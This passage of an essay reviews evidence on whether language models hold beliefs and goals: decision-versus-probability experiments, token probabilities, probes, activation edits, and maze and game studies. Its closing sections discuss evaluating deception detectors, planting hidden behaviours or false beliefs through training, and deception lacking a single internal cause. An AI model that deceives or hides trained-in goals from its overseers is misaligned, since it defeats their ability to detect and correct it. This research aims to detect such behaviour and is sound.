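Three of the questions asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale and as a choice among ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers to a case, and that the answers are otherwise independent. For a decision *j* with two options, they fitted

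log-odds of choosing "yes" = *α(j)* + *β(j)* × log-odds of *z*,

with *β(j)* above zero, so that a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. The written probability has to equal *z* on average.

They then estimated *z* for new cases from the three probability questions and used it to predict the decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probabilities. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves made almost no difference.

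A single written probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers together. It captured over 90% of the predictive performance above chance in the best models, but less in weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder therefore agree with Yamin and colleagues that the written probabilities of strong models are informative, and their method doesn't treat ordinary noise in those probabilities as a sign of hidden knowledge.

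Most of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. The first set a probability threshold at which the model should act. The second made missing a real case *r* times as bad as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that gains *r* points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. If the event has probability *p*, the bet is worth taking when *pr* − (1 − *p*) is positive, which means *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). The second prompt leads to the same rule. For *r* = 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds are 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

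GPT-5.6 Terra switched from "no" to "yes" at values of *z* close to these thresholds in all three versions. Weaker models often switched at different points depending on the wording, and many needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to take the equivalent decision. Someone who states a probability of 60% and refuses a bet at two to one gives up an expected gain of 0.8 points. He may still have a credence and refuse because he dislikes risk. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, which they convert inconsistently into numbers and decisions.

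Smolin and Wilder also fitted the method on two of the wordings, or two of the domains, and used it to predict decisions on the third. The strongest models' decisions remained highly predictable. The method could have failed this test, and partly did for the weaker models, so the result is more than a redescription of the data.

### What the utility may depend on

Both experiments assume, without testing it, that utility can depend on the action and the outcome but not on the input. Without this restriction, a utility function that rewards whatever the model does after each description would again explain any behaviour, without attributing to the model any beliefs about the patient. The restriction still allows state-dependent utility, since a treatment can be worth more to a sick patient than to a healthy one.

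It can still be wrong. Suppose a model states a 0.2 probability of kidney disease for each patient in a group, half of them old and half young. The disease is present in 30% of the old patients and 10% of the young ones, and the model screens only the old ones. Its choices predict the disease better than its stated probability does, so sufficiency fails. Under the restriction, the model must be using information about age that it left out of its report. But it may actually have a credence of 0.2 for every patient and treat a missed diagnosis as worse in an old patient. The descriptions, stated probabilities, actions and outcomes are the same in both cases.

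Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no observation can distinguish an agent with beliefs about the outcome from one whose preferences happen to track the outcome through the input. They choose to count whatever predicts the outcome as belief. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, thinks some such standard of rationality is unavoidable, because sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour.

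Even with this restriction, decisions alone don't determine the size of the credences, just as Anna's and Ben's choices about umbrellas didn't determine theirs. A model that assigned twice the odds of disease to every patient, but gave half as much weight to a missed case, would screen exactly the same people. Smolin and Wilder determine the size by requiring the written probability to match *z* on average.

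Some independent evidence supports this choice for the strongest models. The bets and penalties for errors in the prompts don't mention a probability, yet GPT-5.6 Terra switches its decision close to where its written probabilities imply that it should. Its real odds could be twice as high, but that would be a contrived explanation, because the model would have to understate them in writing, misread every threshold and discount every stated payoff, all by the same factor.

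The experiments provide much less evidence about goals. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt sets the threshold or the stakes, and a strong model largely follows it. The prompt for the other decision gives no stakes, so the trade-off between a missed case and a false alarm must come from the model or from the people whose writing it learned from. A network that only predicts what a numerate adviser would write could do all of this, and the credence might then belong to the simulated character. A defender of the forecasting view can therefore accept nearly all of these results. They support attributing credences to strong models or their characters, but most of the utilities come from people.

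### Token probabilities as "model belief"

It would be simpler to read a credence straight from the output distribution, without any of these extra questions. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, propose this for market researchers who use language models to imitate consumers. Suppose a model has to choose between two brands of nappies. At the *token* (a word or fragment of a word) that settles the choice, the network gives each brand *j* a probability *P(j)*. Sun and Zhang define the model's belief as

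*b(j)* = *P(j)* / Σ *P(k)*,

where the sum covers the options on offer.

If the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the average of *b(j)* over many runs provably equals the long-run frequency with which the model picks *j*. This is because *b(j)* is the chance of picking *j* given the text written so far, and averaging over all the texts the model might have written gives the overall frequency. One probability contains more information than one pick, so estimating the frequency from *b(j)* takes less computation than counting picks. In a study of how simulated shoppers respond to prices, it reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 20.

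The theorem would also hold for a machine with no beliefs, so it doesn't justify the name. Sun and Zhang describe the quantity as the model's estimate of how likely each next token should be, but they also compare it to the strength of a consumer's preference. The first description treats the model as a forecaster, and the second as something like a soft maximiser.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request in 100 separate calls. When the requested probability was 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of the 100 calls. All eight models went from almost never answering "1" to almost always doing so as the requested probability passed 0.5. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum had almost no effect.

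A requested probability is an instruction rather than a belief, but another of their experiments involves a probability that is closer to a credence. A fragment of genetic material matches two genes equally well. Of the fragments already identified, 1,000 came from gene A and 1,500 from gene B, so the new one has a 40% chance of coming from A. The model must assign it to one gene, and the final totals are meant to reflect the activity of the two genes, so the model should answer A 40% of the time. All five models tested calculated the 40% in their reasoning but almost never answered A.

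When a model has just written down a credence of 40% in an answer but almost never gives that answer, the frequency is a poor guide to the credence. The models behaved as though they followed the plurality rule, which gets the most individual fragments right but defeats the stated aim. A Thompson sampler with the same credences would have mixed its answers. When Yang and Zhang asked for several answers in one text, the later answers compensated for the earlier ones, so the average came closer to the target. But the totals were too regular. When the requested probability of a "1" was 0.15, most models gave exactly one "1" in ten answers far more often than independent draws would.

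Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with a single right answer produced or strengthened this tendency. They tested only finished assistants, so their results aren't evidence against reading a purely pretrained network's probabilities as estimates of frequencies.

Pal and colleagues found a different problem with token probabilities in assistants. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, recorded the probability of T for diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and recorded it again. They also had the model estimate how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. The average squared gap between the recorded and calculated probabilities ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 to about 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability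 predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, despite the extra evidence. Pal and colleagues allow that poor methods of extracting confidence may cause some of these inconsistencies. The token probability may not be the model's credence, which would also weaken the finding that models bet against their beliefs, at least where it rests on the T and F answers.

### From a frequency back to a credence

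Many assistants write out reasoning before they answer, and software samples that reasoning at random too. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning. The model's decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same piece of reasoning than from those that followed a different one.

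A frequency taken over whole answers can therefore hide different states. Suppose half of the possible reasoning about the clinical note leads to drug A with probability 0.98 and the other half leads to it with probability 0.42. Over many runs the model answers A 70% of the time, although no single piece of reasoning gives A a probability near 0.7. Wilder asks whether a belief belongs to the network, to the network with a certain prompt, or to the network with a whole conversation. If it belongs to the network with a whole conversation, the overall frequency describes a population of believers rather than any one of them.

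Even for a fixed text, the probability of a decision can be much higher or lower than the credence behind it. In Smolin and Wilder's results, the strongest models come close to a threshold rule, so they almost always or almost never act unless *z* is near the threshold. Suppose the log-odds of prescribing drug A are five times the gap between the log-odds of the credence and those of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a model that prescribes A 70% of the time has a credence of 0.54 that the patient needs it. If the threshold is 0.1 because A is cheap and safe, the same 70% corresponds to a credence of 0.12. An experimenter can't infer the threshold from the 70% alone, but she can estimate it by changing the stakes in the prompt and observing where the model switches.

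## Evidence from inside the network

With an open model, an investigator can observe the answers and also record every number the network computes on the way to them, change some of those numbers and run the network again. She can therefore look for separate parts of the network that function as a belief and as a goal.

A network that represents beliefs and goals separately would have one part that tracks how likely each state of the world is, and that responds to evidence. A second part would rank outcomes, and a further step would combine the two into an answer. Editing the first part should change the answers in the way new evidence would, and editing the second should change them in the way new stakes would.

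### Two networks with the same output

Suppose again that drug A cures only infection X and drug B cures only infection Y. One network estimates how often doctors continue such a note with A and outputs that frequency, 0.7. Another network computes a credence of 0.7 in infection X and stores a value of 1 for each cure. It subtracts the expected value of B from that of A (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4) and divides the difference by a temperature of 0.472. This gives log-odds of 0.847 for A, so the second network also outputs A with probability 0.7.

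An investigator who edits the second network should see these results:

| Edit | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Credence in X set to 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Value of curing Y set to 5 | 0.16 |
| Both values set to 0 | 0.50 |
| Both values set to 0 and credence in X set to 0.3 | 0.50 |

The last two rows test the combining step. If neither cure has any value, the credence should stop affecting the choice. Changing the credence should also change the network's answer when asked which infection the patient has, but changing the values should not.

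The network that estimates frequencies has only one relevant number. Setting it to 0.3 changes the answer, but one could equally describe the edit as a change of belief or a change of preference.

### What a probe can show

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands, for every word. These numbers are called *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate model that researchers train to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether the patient has infection X. A *linear* probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can do little computation of its own.

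If a probe does well on new notes, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A probe might recover the patient's surname from the activations even if the surname has no effect on the prescription. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations that encode it and check whether the output changes as expected.

Probes can also miss errors of scale, because researchers usually train them on the true answers. Suppose a network represents the odds of infection X as twice what they should be for every patient. A probe trained to predict the true log-odds will learn to subtract log 2 and will output the correct odds. It would miss the same kind of exaggeration that decisions alone could not reveal.

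In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating something inside a network as a belief. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

- *accuracy*: the decoded answers are mostly right on subjects where the network ought to have true beliefs;
- *coherence*: they roughly obey logic and probability, and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence;
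- *uniformity*: the same method of decoding works across different subjects;
- *use*: the network relies on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, to produce its output.

A probe's accuracy alone is poor evidence that it detects what a network believes. Some early probes identified true statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" well, but their training data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true", and representing the former would help a network predict what people write.

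The use condition is the hardest to test, because an investigator needs some idea of the network's goal to predict how editing a belief should change what the network writes. A network that aims to inform its reader and one that aims to deceive them both do better with true beliefs, but they write different things.

### Posteriors in the activations

Researchers avoid some of these difficulties with artificial data for which they can calculate the ideal credences. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move.

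One simple machine repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the random digit comes next. If he sees "10" instead, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. He should predict 0 with probability 0.5 in both cases, but his posteriors over the machine's states are different. He already knows the state after "01", but after "10" he has to see the next digit to learn it.

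A network could output the right probabilities at this point without distinguishing the two cases, but it would then do worse on later digits. Shai and colleagues tested whether a trained network distinguishes such cases, using a machine that emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. An ideal observer of this machine has 36 possible posteriors, many of which imply the same prediction. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between the correct posteriors with an *R²* (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) of 0.95. They matched the distances between next-symbol predictions with an *R²* of 0.31.

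The researchers found this structure only when they combined the activations from all layers. The last layer can drop any distinction that the next symbol doesn't depend on, so the output distribution may reveal less than the network has computed.

For a machine with three hidden states, each posterior is a point in a triangle, and the possible posteriors form a fractal. A linear probe recovered this fractal from the network's 64 activations. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, so it was not an artifact of fitting the probe.

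In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure in six open language models not trained for this task. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the correct posteriors with an *R²* between 0.83 and 0.99.

Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations for the last ten letters to encode a different posterior. Edits in the last third of the layers worked best. They moved the model's predictions towards those the new posterior implies, and the result was sometimes as accurate as the unedited model's ordinary predictions. Inserting a random posterior had no such effect. Balcells and colleagues note that the next-letter probabilities are a function of the posterior, so the edit may have worked only by changing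 those probabilities. They have not settled whether the rest of the posterior affects later predictions.

These experiments are good evidence that a network trained on prediction can contain something that follows Bayes' rule and influences its output. They provide no evidence of a preference ranking, because a stream of letters contains no outcomes to rank. A forecaster, a soft maximiser and a Thompson sampler could all contain the same posterior.

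### From a belief to a move

In a game with stated payoffs, a model can act on its beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) in three kinds of game. In the simplest, a model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent who does the same. The prompt gives the payoffs and all past moves, and the model has to infer the opponent's strategy. The other games were a three-player version of poker and The Chameleon, in which players try to find out which of them doesn't know a secret word.

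The researchers trained linear probes on middle-layer activations taken just before each model chose its move, and also asked the models directly for the same information. The probes were more accurate than the models' reports for four of the five quantities tested, including the opponent's strategy and an opposing player's card. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not use an ordinary trained probe.

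A probe might do the inference itself, so Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple models on the raw information in the prompt. These models did nearly as well as the probes at estimating the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting past moves. They stayed near chance on quantities that take more calculation, such as the game's equilibrium, so the networks must have computed those quantities.

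The models' beliefs followed their observations less closely as the inference became harder. When the opponent was one of two types and the prompt gave each type's strategy, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type had separate strategies for two kinds of round, accuracy fell below 65%. The models' beliefs also responded less to new evidence as the rounds went on. By the tenth round of the simplest game, the correlation between changes in the decoded beliefs and the changes that Bayes' rule requires was less than half its initial value.

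The link from belief to action was weaker still. In about 95% of the simple games, the best reply to the model's decoded belief would have had a higher expected payoff than the model's actual play. Random sampling doesn't explain the difference, because the conclusion held when the researchers used the model's most probable move instead. Llama could have achieved 96% of the possible improvement over its actual play by making the best reply to its decoded belief.

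The researchers then edited the beliefs by pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found. In the simple games, this brought the model's moves closer to those it would make against the corresponding opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The edits did about as well as chance for gpt-oss in poker and for the models in The Chameleon.

Part of the failure came from a bias towards the letter A. When the best reply was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when the best reply was B, the probability of B was much lower and varied widely. The bias stayed with the letter when the researchers changed which option came first. The same bias could affect a clinical note with answers labelled A and B, so some of the 0.7 might reflect neither a belief about the patient nor a preference about his treatment.

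Sobotka and colleagues leave open where the models go wrong in turning beliefs into moves. The models may have an accurate belief and use it badly, or the probe may have found only one component of what the models use. One result suggests that they sometimes bypass the belief. In the hardest version of the task, where the opponent's types differed in their payoffs, the type was often nearly impossible to decode. Yet the larger models chose the best reply most often in this version, perhaps by responding directly to the past moves.

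These models are smaller than the leading ones, for which the researchers could only compare stated beliefs with moves. GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap between the two in games with two actions, but the gap reopened in games with three.

### A map with the goal marked on it

In the games, the probes tested for facts about the opponent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for representations connected with a goal. It studies gpt-oss 20B as the model moves through a maze towards a marked square, one square at a time. The prompt shows the whole maze.

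The researchers trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations and a pair of coordinates, whether the square at those coordinates held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. They ran it on every square to reconstruct the model's "cognitive map". A small neural network used as a probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. On mazes 11 squares wide it reached 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The map was blurred, but the most likely positions it gave for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones. Because only the more powerful probe worked well, some of the map's accuracy may come from computation in the probe itself.

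They then scored each move against the best route through the real maze and against the best route through the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the map. If the map represents the model's beliefs, more than half of its apparent failures to pursue the goal were mistakes about where things were.

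The second figure is striking, but some of the matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good in open space. The moves also agreed with the real maze slightly more often than with the decoded map, so the map leaves out something the model uses. The researchers got higher scores by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also lets more moves count as optimal.

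The model wrote out some reasoning before its first move. After this reasoning, the probes decoded the map less accurately (60%, down from 75%) but the next move more accurately (66%, up from 42%). They also recovered plans of several moves better than chance, though they got the first five moves all right only 7% of the time.

Editing the map was less successful. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain words. They consider the causal link between the map and the moves unproven.

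Representing a goal's location is also different from having the goal. The marked square's position is a fact about the maze, and a model told to *avoid* the square would need the same map as one told to reach it. To find the part that ranks outcomes, researchers would have to find something that differs between the two instructions and reverse it, so that a model told to reach the square avoids it while its map stays the same.

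In the study's behavioural tests, when a maze contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Researchers could also look inside the network for a ranking that favours keys, which would have to come from training because the prompt gave the key no value.

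### Whose ranking it would be

Even if someone finds a part of the network that ranks outcomes, and editing it changes the choices as expected, the ranking may still belong to a simulated character, as in the behavioural tests. For example, a network that predicts a doctor's note by computing what she believes and wants would pass every test in the table of edits.

Networks can represent different agents separately, at least in simple cases. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the combined output of two simple machines, each responding to the other's last action. Linear probes found a posterior for each machine's hidden state in separate parts of the activations, with an *R²* of at least 0.992. The researchers could also replace the posterior for one machine without replacing the other. This moved the predictions about 98% of the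 way to those implied by the edited posteriors, although the posteriors for some other pairs of machines were much harder to edit.

A network can store fewer numbers if it tracks each machine separately. If each machine has three hidden states and the second has three possible actions, a joint posterior needs 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 numbers, while two separate posteriors need (3 − 1) + (3 × 3 − 1) = 10. The saving could be far larger for a network that predicts a conversation between several people.

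These machines have memories but no goals, so the experiment supports the objection only by analogy. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two such machines responding to each other. So if a process can be divided into "agents", that isn't evidence that it contains any, just as finding a reward that a distribution maximises isn't evidence of a goal.

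An experimenter could answer the objection by switching between the doctor's note and the poisoner's diary again and making the same edit to the ranking in both. The ranking belongs to the character if the edit affects only the doctor's choices, but is better attributed to the network if the edit changes every character's choices in the same direction. Ehrlich and colleagues made separate edits of this kind for beliefs, in networks far simpler than a language model. The test for goals requires a ranking to edit, and experiments with games and mazes have not yet found one.

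### When beliefs and goals are both uncertain

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises a more general problem. An observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. With animals, observers can usually assume that the desires include food, safety and mating, and infer beliefs from behaviour. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. Its beliefs also change easily with the prompt, and a description of a situation can prompt the model to play a role. Inference is harder still because there is no distinction between a model's actions and its utterances.

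The last difficulty is smaller for models that use software tools or play games, because their moves are separate from their reports. An investigator can edit a belief and check whether the report and the move both change to match. Sobotka and colleagues did part of this by comparing decoded beliefs, reports and moves in the same games, and by measuring how the moves responded to edits. They also stated the payoffs in the prompt, which supplies the missing goal if the model adopts it.

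An investigator could measure a goal that nobody has supplied by setting the belief herself. In the clinical example, she would edit the network's credence in infection X to a series of values, leave the note unchanged and find where the answer switches from B to A. If it switches at a credence of 0.1, the network treats curing X as nine times as valuable as curing Y, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. This would separate credence from utility, which choices alone cannot do. But it requires a probe with the right scale and reliable edits, and a 70% success rate is not reliable enough.

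Another approach is to train a goal or belief into a model and test whether methods that examine its internals can detect it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* questions whether this avoids the problem. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead them. Training a model on invented documents to give it a false belief sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible, and researchers can't check whether it worked without the same methods they were trying to test.

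*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares four techniques for finding planted behaviours from inside a network and concludes that their success depends strongly on how the researchers trained the behaviour in. The differences between training methods did not consistently carry over to other behaviours, techniques or types of model. A technique that finds a planted goal may therefore miss one that arose in ordinary training.

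Failing to find a goal represented inside a network is weak evidence that the network doesn't have one. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program need not have any part that represents them, since each can result from a new search. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* uses this example to argue that deception might have no common internal cause, and the same could be true of a goal. A network might reliably steer towards an outcome without having any one part that ranks it highly.
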